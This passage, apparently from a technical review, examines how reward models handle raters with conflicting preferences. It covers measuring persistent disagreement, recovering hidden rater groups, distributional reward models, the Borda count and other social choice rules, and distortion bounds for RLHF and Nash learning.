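The disagreement over prose and lists is by far the largest. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose, against the majority. This is some of the best evidence that real raters have lasting, opposed preferences on a feature, but the opposition is mild. When one of two otherwise equal responses is more prose-like by one standard deviation, the average rater picks it 41% of the time. Raters who lean toward prose have an average weight of about 0.23, so they pick it 56% of the time. Ann and Dan, at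 95% and 5%, are much further apart. Counting only the signs of raters' weights is misleading, because 39% of raters go against the majority on outdoor activities (last row) even though hardly anyone cares about that feature.

Raters in Community Alignment also share a strong preference for direct, relevant responses, which have a win rate 36 points higher. People who disagree about lists have a large shared component s and a small opposed component d.

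This explains why separate models for each rater gain so little on real data. Movva and colleagues used sixteen of a rater's conversations to fit a personal weight for prose, then predicted that rater's choices in the remaining ones. This raised AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks outcomes, by at most 1.1%. Because the gain appeared on new conversations, the preference for prose must persist to some degree, but the gain is small even though prose is the feature that divides raters most. On the same dataset, Eldagla and colleagues' personal weights made almost no difference.

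The weight raters put on prose varies with their age, education and gender, and the weight they put on cultural and spiritual reflections varies most clearly with their politics. Statistical tests suggest these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but with so many comparisons, even a small difference would pass.

### Conditions that raise or lower conflict

How much conflict to expect depends heavily on the subject of the prompt. Before PRISM's participants talked to any model, they scored how important various qualities are in an AI system. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People largely agree that answers should be true and well written, so prompts that can be judged on those grounds should cause little conflict.

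In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public compared 209 pairs of responses on general knowledge, logic, tables, mathematics and similar subjects. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the rest, one group called a tie and the other didn't.

Political questions that divide a population evenly are at the other extreme. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges based on ethnicity and 48% favored equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia favored equal treatment. If a reward model were trained on votes about this question, the votes would come from groups that really do want opposite things.

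But people who hold opposite views may still accept the same answer. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians which of three responses to each of 107 value-laden prompts were acceptable. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority of the three people who judged them. This mainly reflects the participants' leniency, since they accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptances at that rate would have produced about 81%. The result still matters for how developers collect data, because if participants had been forced to pick one winner, many would have had to choose between two responses they found acceptable, and their votes could have looked like conflict.

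Instructions can create conflict or suppress it. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each can be consistent, so asking them again wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. Narrow questions leave less room for different interpretations. In *PairPref* (2026), annotators judged whether a stated preference applied to a given situation and agreed 99% of the time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and when they saw a pair again much later, no rating moved by more than one point. A strict rubric reduces conflict partly because raters must set their own tastes aside, so the model's eventual users may still disagree as much as before.

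Refusals and style leave more to the rater's judgment. How often they cause conflict depends on the prompts, which is probably why pairs in which both responses refuse, but in different ways, make up 20% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2.

Conflict also depends on whether the responses differ in the ways people care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a grieving user who might want spiritual comfort or a secular response. If every response is secular, the votes can't show who would have preferred a spiritual one. They sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 language models, and in 60% to 80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values, or none stressed security. They also had GPT-4o label PRISM's responses according to one of these values. Models trained on these labels beat the originals only about half the time, compared with 70%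 to 90% when one model wrote the four responses to express diverse values. Community Alignment uses responses written in this way, so it should reveal more conflict than the same raters' votes on ordinary responses would.

Raters can still disagree about very similar responses. *Beyond the Binary* identifies paraphrases as one of two common sources of disagreement between users, along with prompts that have several correct answers. If two responses say the same thing in slightly different words, raters have little basis for choosing between them and may split almost at random. Similar pairs can therefore increase disagreement while hiding lasting differences in taste.

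A more varied pool of raters will usually disagree more, as Aroyo and colleagues observed in DICES. The 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF came from only 115 people. Only one person judged each prompt, and there is no record of who the raters were, so nobody can tell from the published votes how much they disagreed.

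## Can conflict be told from noise in the data?

If raters split evenly between a long response and a short one, the count alone can't show whether they are all indifferent, or half are sure the long one is better and half are sure the short one is. If they are indifferent, nobody will mind which response the model gives, but if they disagree, either response will disappoint half of them.

### What a second vote adds

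We can tell the two cases apart by having each person also compare a long and a short answer to a second question. The table shows how often each combination of choices would occur in three populations. The weakly opposed groups have reward gaps of +1 and −1, so their members choose the length they prefer 73% of the time.

| First vote, second vote | Everyone indifferent | Two halves, weakly opposed | Two halves, certain and opposed |
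|---|---|---|---|
| Long, long | 25% | 30% | 50% |
| Long, short | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Short, long | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Short, short | 25% | 30% | 50% |

Long responses win half the votes on each question in every column, so the data from all three populations look the same to a developer who has discarded the raters' identities. A developer who knows which two votes came from the same person can tell the populations apart.

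Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a measurement. Count a vote for the long response as +1 and a vote for the short one as −1, and let m be the average vote a rater would give if asked afresh many times. Persistent disagreement is the variance of m across raters. It is 0 if everyone has the same m, and 1 if two equal groups are certain and opposed. They prove that

persistent disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two raters disagree − rate at which one rater gives two different answers)

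In all three columns, two different raters disagree half of the time. A single rater asked the same question twice gives different answers 50%, 39% and 0% of the time, so persistent disagreement is 0, 0.21 and 1 respectively.

The proof assumes that the rater sees the same pair twice and answers independently each time. People who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which looks like a lasting preference. Asking about a different pair avoids this, but then the result also depends on how similar the two pairs are. Weak conflict takes many raters to detect. If 100 people vote twice on an evenly split pair, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2, so this estimate could barely distinguish the weakly opposed groups from indifferent people.

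If each rater votes only once on a pair, a 70/30 split is compatible with any level of persistent disagreement from 0, where every rater picks the winner 70% of the time, to 0.84, where 70% of raters are certain of one answer and 30% of the other. Up to 60% of the raters might have no preference. A "no preference" button reveals these raters, but second votes don't, because someone who has to choose without a preference is as inconsistent as someone whose preference keeps changing. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who had to decide, pair by pair, whether to average out the disagreement, personalise, or ask for more information. The decisions were close to chance with anonymous votes alone, and all three were reliable only when repeated votes were combined with a "no preference" option.

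Persistent disagreement can still come from different readings of the instructions instead of different tastes.

### Recovering hidden groups from pooled votes

If votes aren't linked to raters, a developer can't detect hidden groups from one pair of responses, but can sometimes detect them from several pairs together. With n responses to a prompt, the developer can observe n(n − 1)/2 pooled preferences, each of which gives one equation. If there are two groups and each follows the Bradley-Terry model, there are 2n − 1 unknowns: n − 1 reward gaps for each group, plus the larger group's share. Four responses give six equations for seven unknowns, which is too few, while five responses give ten equations for nine unknowns.

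Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that five items are enough to identify the preferences of two groups for almost all parameter values. They rewrote the equations as polynomials and used a result from algebraic geometry by which almost all cases have the same number of solutions, so they only had to check one well-behaved example by computer. The solution is unique except for which group is labeled first. The theorem assumes unlimited data.

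"Almost all" allows exceptions, and Zhao and Xia (2019) had already constructed some in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*. In their construction, every group considers all the options but one equally good. Suppose the remaining option beats each of the others 60% of the time. Two equally sized groups could produce that figure by preferring it 90% and 30% of the time, or 70% and 50%. Adding more of the equally good options wouldn't help tell these cases apart, since each would only repeat the 60%.

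Exactly opposed groups of equal size are also an exception, because their pooled preferences split 50/50 on every pair of responses, whatever each group wants. In an example adapted from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, one response contains jokes, another contains emojis and a third is plain. In one population, half of the raters like both jokes and emojis and the other half dislike both. In another, half like jokes and dislike emojis, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations, so nobody can tell from the pooled comparisons which population produced them.

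Opposed groups of unequal size are an exception too, as a little algebra shows. If the larger group has share p and a reward gap of t,

p σ(t) + (1 − p) σ(−t) = (2p − 1) σ(t) + (2 − 2p) × ½

With p = 0.8, the right-hand side describes a population in which 60% of raters share the larger group's preferences and 40% choose at random. Its pooled preferences are identical to those of a population split 80/20 between opposed groups, on every pair and for any number of responses. A developer could conclude that 40% of the raters are careless and should be removed, when in fact 20% want the opposite of what the rest want.

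Real groups are hardly ever exact opposites, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that in practice developers can assume that such special cases don't occur. But groups that are nearly opposed leave very little evidence in pooled data. In the earlier example with an 80/20 split and three responses, a single scale fits so well that it would take more than 1,500 comparisons of those responses to favor the true pooled preferences over that scale by 1,000 to 1. Most datasets have one to five votes per pair. A reward model can combine evidence from many prompts, but then a poor fit might only mean that the model lacks some relevant feature. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

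Rankings are much more informative than pairs. Zhao and Xia prove that two groups can always be recovered, again with unlimited data, if raters rank four options or name their top three in order. A combination of choices from sets of two, three and four options also suffices. A ranking works because it links several comparisons by the same person. Suppose the raters of jokes and emojis have rewards of +2 for what they like, −2 for what they dislike and 0 for the plain response. If they pick the best of the three, the plain response wins 43% of the time when the same people like both jokes and emojis, and 12% of the time when different people do. A developer who splits such choices into anonymous pairs loses this information.

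### One rater who likes both, or two who like one each

Some mistakes come from the model rather than the data. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes two hypothetical people who rate coffee at various temperatures. One loves iced coffee and the other hot, and nobody records who gave which rating. A model trained on their comparisons learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys.

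The two drinkers share a dislike of extreme temperatures, which favors the middle of the range. Their opposed preferences about warmth largely cancel, so this shared dislike decides the result. Lukewarm coffee is also a reasonable second choice for both, since the lover of iced coffee prefers it to hot and the lover of hot coffee prefers it to iced.

The data would look different if they came from one person who liked both iced and hot coffee. With the numbers Dumoulin and colleagues chose, that person would pick iced over lukewarm 98% of the time and hot over lukewarm 96% of the time. Pooling the choices of the two separate drinkers gives 40% and 57%. The training procedure still treats each dataset as the work of one person and finds the single set of tastes that fits it best. The difference between the datasets also depends on which drinks the developer compares. If iced and hot coffee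 were equally popular and the raters never tasted lukewarm, both datasets would show an even split.

A repeat of the experiment used sentences. A small language model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) acted as a rater who liked short text, and another trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens acted as a rater who liked long text. One of the two raters, picked at random, made the choice for each of 32,768 pairs. The model trained on these choices wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either rater would have. A model trained on the choices of a single simulated rater who liked both short and long sentences learned to write both kinds.

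Dumoulin and colleagues also tried to separate the raters without using their names, by fitting two sets of preferences at once. This worked for coffee, where they specified that there were two groups, but failed for sentences.

### Predicting a spread of scores

If the groups can't be recovered, perhaps a model can at least flag the responses that people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who also proved that a single reward model ranks responses by Borda count, designed distributional preference learning for this purpose. Their model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In the simplest version the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which the network predicts from the text. If a rater picks y over y′, the loss is

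−ln Φ( (μ(y) − μ(y′)) / √(σ(y)² + σ(y′)²) )

The function Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the chance that a score drawn for y exceeds one drawn for y′. If the mean for y is higher by 1, that chance is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2.

An even split could mean that two responses have similar means or that at least one has a wide spread. The model distinguishes these cases using comparisons of each response with many others. A mediocre response with a narrow spread loses to good responses and beats bad ones, while a response that half of the raters love and half hate wins about 50% of the time against either. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was its number, a. From 0.8 upward, its value was either 2a or 0, with equal probability.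 The model correctly predicted wide spreads for the options above 0.8.

They summarise a whole dataset with

r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ across responses + average σ²)

A value near 1 means the text explains nearly all of the variation in scores. Lower values mean more of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was. This approach was tested on the Anthropic dataset whose raters followed different instructions in different parts. A second, categorical version of the model predicts probabilities for evenly spaced scores instead of a mean and standard deviation.

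| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful part | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmless part | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both parts combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions had their lowest r² on the combined data, so the method detected a problem without information about the two sets of instructions. But the absolute values mean little, because an r² of 0.53 came from mixed instructions in one version and from a single set in the other. To interpret the number, a developer needs similar data without the conflict, and is unlikely to have such data without already knowing whether there is a conflict.

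The spread also helped to penalise harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues took prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. The categorical model did so 32% of the time when the researchers compared average scores, but only 13% when they compared scores near the bottom of each range (the 1st percentile). Harmful answers had scored well under one set of instructions and badly under the other, so comparing the low scores penalised them. The categorical model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions stayed at 66%.

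A wide spread still isn't proof of conflict, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a rater's own random errors as hidden context. Their loss uses one anonymous vote at a time, so the limits that Saravanan and colleagues proved apply to it. If Ann's and Dan's groups are the same size, the model can fit their even splits perfectly by giving all responses the same mean and any spread. It could fit votes from indifferent raters the same way.

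### Do reward models notice divisive pairs?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues had several votes on every pair in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so they could check whether reward models treat divisive pairs differently. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, using a single label for each response that combined the raters' scores. The model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 on average when no rater rejected the majority's choice, and by 0.86 when most raters called a tie. When raters had significant preferences in both directions, the difference was 1.34. The model therefore favored one response almost as strongly on the most divisive pairs as on those where people agreed.

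Training a Bradley-Terry model on every vote instead of the majority's verdict made it less confident even on pairs where raters agreed. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave to the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on those pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties.

Using a chatbot as the judge didn't separate divisive pairs from agreed ones either. It declared a winner on 76% of the most divisive MultiPref pairs and on 73% of the pairs where raters agreed. This affects how developers compare models. On 21 test prompts where some models complied and others refused, another chatbot judge favored compliance every time.

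Zhang, Wang and colleagues then built their own distributional models, which learn from all the votes on each pair, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. In the version for both datasets, a score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. The model learns to match the share of raters in each category. This gives it information that a choice between two responses lacks, because raters can say they are indifferent. Another version, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5 and treats the response as divisive if both 1s and 5s are likely.

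The measure of detection was AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random divisive pair above a random pair that isn't divisive. Guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, a small difference between a pair's two scores counted as a sign of division.

| Method | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdict | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.44 | 0.49 |
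| Loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Distributional, slight and significant preferences | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Distributional, scores from 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

The best distributional model improves on ordinary reward models by about 0.16 on each dataset. The version for both datasets predicts which response people prefer as accurately as an ordinary model does, but Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss function reduced that accuracy to 53% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2.

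An AUROC of 0.62 is still low. Strongly divided pairs make up 11% of MultiPref. If the detector's scores are roughly normally distributed and a developer flags the top 10% of pairs, about 20% of the flagged pairs will be strongly divided, compared with 11% if the developer picked pairs at random.

Part of the gain also comes from a weak baseline. Nemotron, a much larger public reward model, had an AUROC of 0.40 on MultiPref, which means divisive pairs tended to have larger score differences than the others. Treating a large difference as the sign of a divisive pair would have given 0.60, almost as good as the distributional model. Perhaps people only form strong opposing preferences when two responses are very different, and such pairs also tend to get very different scores.

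The detector was more useful for finding prompts to inspect by hand. Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran it on the responses of five leading models to WildBench, a set of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts it predicted would be most divisive. In 42% of them, some models had complied and others had refused. Another 16% were ambiguous requests.

### Who disagrees, and in which direction

Even a perfect prediction of the spread would not show whether the same raters like both responses, which a developer needs to know to serve both sides. In the example of jokes and emojis, half of the raters like each response and half dislike it, so both responses have the same mean and the same wide spread, whether or not the same raters like both. If the same raters like both, nobody strongly prefers one to the other, and the developer needs a playful model and a plain one. If different raters like each,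 the two groups strongly disagree about which response is better, and the developer needs one model that jokes and another that uses emojis.

The missing information is how one person's scores for different responses are related. The model of Siththaranjan and colleagues draws the two scores independently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues allow for a correlation during training, but they set it from the share of raters who called a tie, which doesn't show which raters liked which response. A spread in scores also doesn't identify which users like a response and which don't, so a developer who finds a divisive response still doesn't know whom to show it to. To find out, the developer could ask each user to compare the jokes with the plain response and then the emojis with the plain response, and record both answers under that user.

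## How do aggregation methods treat opposed groups?

A developer who serves everyone with one model has to combine the raters' preferences. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, offers many rules for doing this. Ordinary reward-model training already applies one of them, even if the developer didn't intend it.

### Pooled training as a Borda count

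In the 18th century Jean-Charles de Borda championed a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. With pairwise comparisons, the Borda count of a response is its average rate of winning against the others:

BC(y) = average over all y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single reward model scores response y above response y′ exactly when y has the higher Borda count. They assume unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

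Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by actual average win rate. At the best fit, no small change to one response's score lowers the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to that score is zero. This slope is proportional to the response's average predicted win rate minus its average actual win rate, so the two averages are equal. All responses face the same set of opponents, so a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, and therefore a higher actual one. In the earlier example with an 80/20 split, the model predicted that response C would beat its two rivals 69% and 83% of the time, and the actual rates were 73% and 79%. Both pairs average 76%.

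Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO. Relative to the reference model, DPO most increases the probability of the responses with the highest Borda counts. Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. If the groups are opposed, keeping only the majority's choice removes the smaller group's votes from the training data.

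Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters make no errors, a response's Borda count is also its average percentile across the raters' rankings of all the responses. A response at the bottom of someone's ranking therefore counts the same whether that person finds it slightly worse than the rest or intolerable.

A natural alternative is to maximise average utility, where utility is a number for how much a person values a response. Each rater's utility for a response can be written as the population average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent from one response to the next and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution for each, the Borda count and a single reward model both rank responses by average utility. Random slips of judgment can meet these conditions, but opposed tastes don't, because someone who likes one formal response more than average will usually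 like the next one more than average too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the other case with a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. If 80% of customers each lose 0.1 from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 1, mentioning it has an average benefit of 0.12 but loses the vote by 80 to 20.

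Ignoring strength of feeling isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also show that the Borda count can rank some responses in the wrong order even when the response with the higher average utility wins the majority vote on every pair.

### A compromise under four rules

Suppose 60% of raters value response A at 1, response C at 0.7 and response B at 0. The other 40% value B at 1, C at 0.7 and A at 0. C is a compromise that everyone likes fairly well. If the raters make no errors, the responses compare as follows.

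| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the 60% group | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40% group | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Borda count | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Rivals beaten in a majority vote | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Utility for the worse-off group | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

A has the highest Borda count. It also wins under maximal lotteries, a rule that picks whichever response beats all others in majority votes, if there is one. C wins on average utility and under the max-min rule, which Chakraborty and colleagues used to protect the worst-off group.

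The two voting rules fail to pick C because error-free votes don't show how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Votes with errors give some indication. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards equal to β times their utilities, so that β measures how reliably choices follow utility. Members of the larger group only slightly prefer A to C, so they often pick C by mistake, while members of the smaller group strongly prefer C and rarely err. When β is below about 4.9, C beats A in the pooled vote and wins under all four rules. Between about 4.9 and 6.1, C still has the highest Borda count, but maximal lotteries pick A. Above about 6.1, A wins under both. Raters are quite reliable at these thresholds, since at β = 5 they pick a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 more than 99% of the time.

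If C's value is lowered to 0.5 for everyone, the groups are exactly opposed, because each response's utilities for the two groups add up to 1. No response is better than another for both groups. If the groups are equal in size, every response has a Borda count of 50% and an average utility of 0.5, and no lottery beats any other, so three of the rules are indifferent. The max-min rule selects any outcome that treats the groups equally, such as C or a coin toss between A and B. With a 60/40 split, the other three rules pick A, and max-min still divides the total evenly. None of the rules can increase the total. A better rule can make people better off overall only where a compromise exists. Otherwise, the choice of rule only determines how much each group loses.

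The max-min result also depends on where each group's scale starts, which can't be inferred from comparisons. Adding 1 to the larger group's utilities in the original example changes no votes and leaves C with the highest average utility, but max-min now picks B, the smaller group's favorite. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards (plus a constant) avoids this problem. This rules out max-min unless the developer has another way to put the groups on a common scale.

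### Which responses raters compare

The Borda count of a response depends on which other responses it is compared with. If we add a response D, which both groups value at 0.5, to the first version of the example, C's average win rate rises from 50% to 67% because everyone prefers C to D. A still wins 60% of the time against each of the other responses. C now has the highest Borda count, although nobody has changed their mind about A or C and nobody would choose D. Maximal lotteries still pick A.

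Shirali and colleagues give an example with three responses and two equally common types of user, who hold opposed views on the first two responses. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data. The effect looks dramatic partly because the first two were almost tied, with 49.8% of raters preferring one and 50.2% the other. Shirali and colleagues also find the reversal in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed which answer had the highest Borda count.

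The set of sampled responses is usually arbitrary, because the language model that generates them may write one answer in a dozen ways and another only once. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Procaccia and others that adding near-duplicates of a response can change the learned rewards of unrelated responses. Giving less weight to responses that are similar to many others fixes this, but the developer then has to define when two responses count as similar.

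Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, and that critics have long complained that it rewards blandness. The example with A, B and C shows that this depends on which responses are compared, because C won only once D was included for it to beat. Shirali and colleagues give an example of such blandness with three equally common types of user. One type strongly favors long summaries, another strongly favors short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but medium ones have the highest Borda count, though only by 50.3% to 49.8% under the Bradley-Terry errors they assume.

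A real reward model also can't give every response an arbitrary score, because the same parameters score all of them. Halpern and colleagues credit Ge and others with showing that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this constraint can make the fitted reward rank two responses in the opposite order from every rater in the population. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and comparisons that depend on other features can dominate the fit. Shared parameters, as well as conflict between groups, can therefore hide preferences the groups have in common.

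### Incentives to misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voters can gain by lying under the Borda count, so raters who want to influence a model can too. In the original example with three responses, A wins with an average win rate of 60%, which is the worst outcome for the smaller group. Suppose that group's members pretend to prefer C to B. C then beats B unanimously and wins with an average win rate of 70%, which raises the smaller group's utility from 0 to 0.7.

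The larger group can retaliate by pretending to prefer B to C. If both groups lie, everyone votes the opposite of their true preference between B and C. C's average then falls to 40%, and A wins again. Maximal lotteries aren't vulnerable to the smaller group's lie, because A beats both B and C whatever that group reports.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that removes the incentive to lie.

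Under random dictatorship, the developer picks one rater at random and follows that rater's preferences. A rater's report matters only when it decides the outcome, which encourages honesty, but the method can lower average utility. In the example, the model would produce A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, for an average utility of 0.52, and would never produce the compromise worth 0.7. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also cites a learning method, the Median-of-MLEs, that achieves approximate honesty with noisy comparisons.

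### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats. One distribution beats another if, when a response is drawn from each, a random rater is more likely to prefer the one from the first. The maximal lottery is also the best strategy in a game where two players each pick a response and the player whose response gets more votes scores the difference in votes.

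Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to language models. The developer first trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the chance that a rater prefers the first, without scoring either one. The policy then learns by playing against versions of itself, and the usual KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites an experiment on summarising text in which a model trained this way had a 59.8% win rate against one trained with RLHF, but this figure doesn't measure how opposed groups fared. The method is also harder to optimize, because the policy must do well against its strongest opponent rather than maximize a fixed reward.

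*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends maximal lotteries for language models partly because they spread probability over several responses when people disagree, but they do this only for some disagreements. If 51% of raters prefer one response to all others, the maximal lottery selects it every time, whatever the other 49% prefer. A KL penalty reduces this effect, but only by keeping the policy near the reference model.

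The maximal lottery picks at random among responses when no response beats or ties with all the others. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. In this case, the lottery gives each response a probability of one third.

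Two exactly opposed groups can't produce such a cycle if they are equally reliable. If the groups are the same size, every pair ties. Otherwise, every majority vote follows the larger group's ranking, which has no cycles. Unequal reliability makes a cycle possible. Suppose 60% of raters have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and the other 40% have rewards of 0, −2 and −4. A beats B with 51.4% of the vote and B beats C with 51.4%, but C beats A with 53.6%. The smaller group wins the first two comparisons because it chooses more reliably. Between A and C, both groups choose reliably enough that the larger group wins.

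*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if every rater's ranking is random, the chance of a cycle among the responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real raters share many preferences, so cycles should be rarer. A cycle among poor responses also doesn't matter much if everyone prefers some other response.

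### Richer features and preferences that don't fit a scale

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine how a reward model's features affect its ability to fit such preferences. They call pooled preferences rationalizable if some scalar reward reproduces them. A reward model's excess loss, compared with perfect knowledge of the pooled preferences, splits exactly into two parts:

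excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss arises because responses with the same features must receive the same score. The agreement cost measures how far the preferences between responses with different features are from fitting any scale. Richer features reduce the embedding loss, but they can raise the agreement cost by revealing preference cycles that coarser features hid.

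In one example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. A model with no features predicts 50% for every pair and has an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. A model that can distinguish all three responses has the same excess loss, because its best scores are equal by symmetry, but all of that loss is agreement cost.

The example suggests a limit to the tradeoff. Adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the full population, because the model doesn't have to use them. In experiments on simulated preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong, Yu and Poupart often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. The loss probably rises beyond that point because of imperfect fitting or restrictions on the scores. The researchers prove that training the features and the scores together isn't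 guaranteed to find the best balance.

When two groups are the same size and have opposite preferences, there is no tradeoff, because a constant reward fits their pooled preferences perfectly whatever features the model uses. Both parts of the excess loss are measured against the pooled preferences, so neither includes the loss from discarding the raters' identities.

### How much average utility can a method lose?

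Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility an aggregation method can lose, using a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility any single policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means the method does as well as the best single policy. The analysis assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same β.

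If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. RLHF without a KL constraint does worse, with a distortion that is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the expression above.

| β | Chance of picking utility 1 over utility 0 | Nash learning, and best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
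|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee for Nash learning follows from bounding the logistic curve with straight lines. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u / 4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β

Let u be a user's utility for a response from the Nash policy and v the utility for a response from the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of the votes against any permitted rival, so the left side is at least zero on average. The right side must be too, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1 / (4ℓ) times the Nash policy's, which is the ratio in the expression above.

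The lower limit comes from a population of two opposed groups. At β = 5, suppose that 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Apart from an added constant, the majority's utilities are the minority's multiplied by −0.01. Every comparison then splits almost exactly evenly, so no method can identify the special response, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

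This calculation relies on everyone having the same β, so that erratic choices always mean weak preferences. The same votes could come from a majority who cared as much as the minority but rated carelessly. The special response would then be a bad choice, and no one could distinguish the two cases using comparisons alone.

With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, one of which appears in nearly all the comparisons but is almost never produced by the reference model. The reward model fits the common comparisons well but ranks the other two responses in the wrong order. The KL constraint limits the policy to those two, so RLHF favors the one that only a tiny minority values. If the developer samples the two responses in a pair in a correlated way,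 the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

### A guarantee for each group

Low distortion doesn't protect a minority, because always producing the majority's favorite can give the highest possible average utility. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore seek a guarantee for each group. They let the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, and compare each group's average utility with what it would get from its own best fixed lottery. With enough data, their algorithm matches the limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even if the groups overlap and each user supplies only one comparison.

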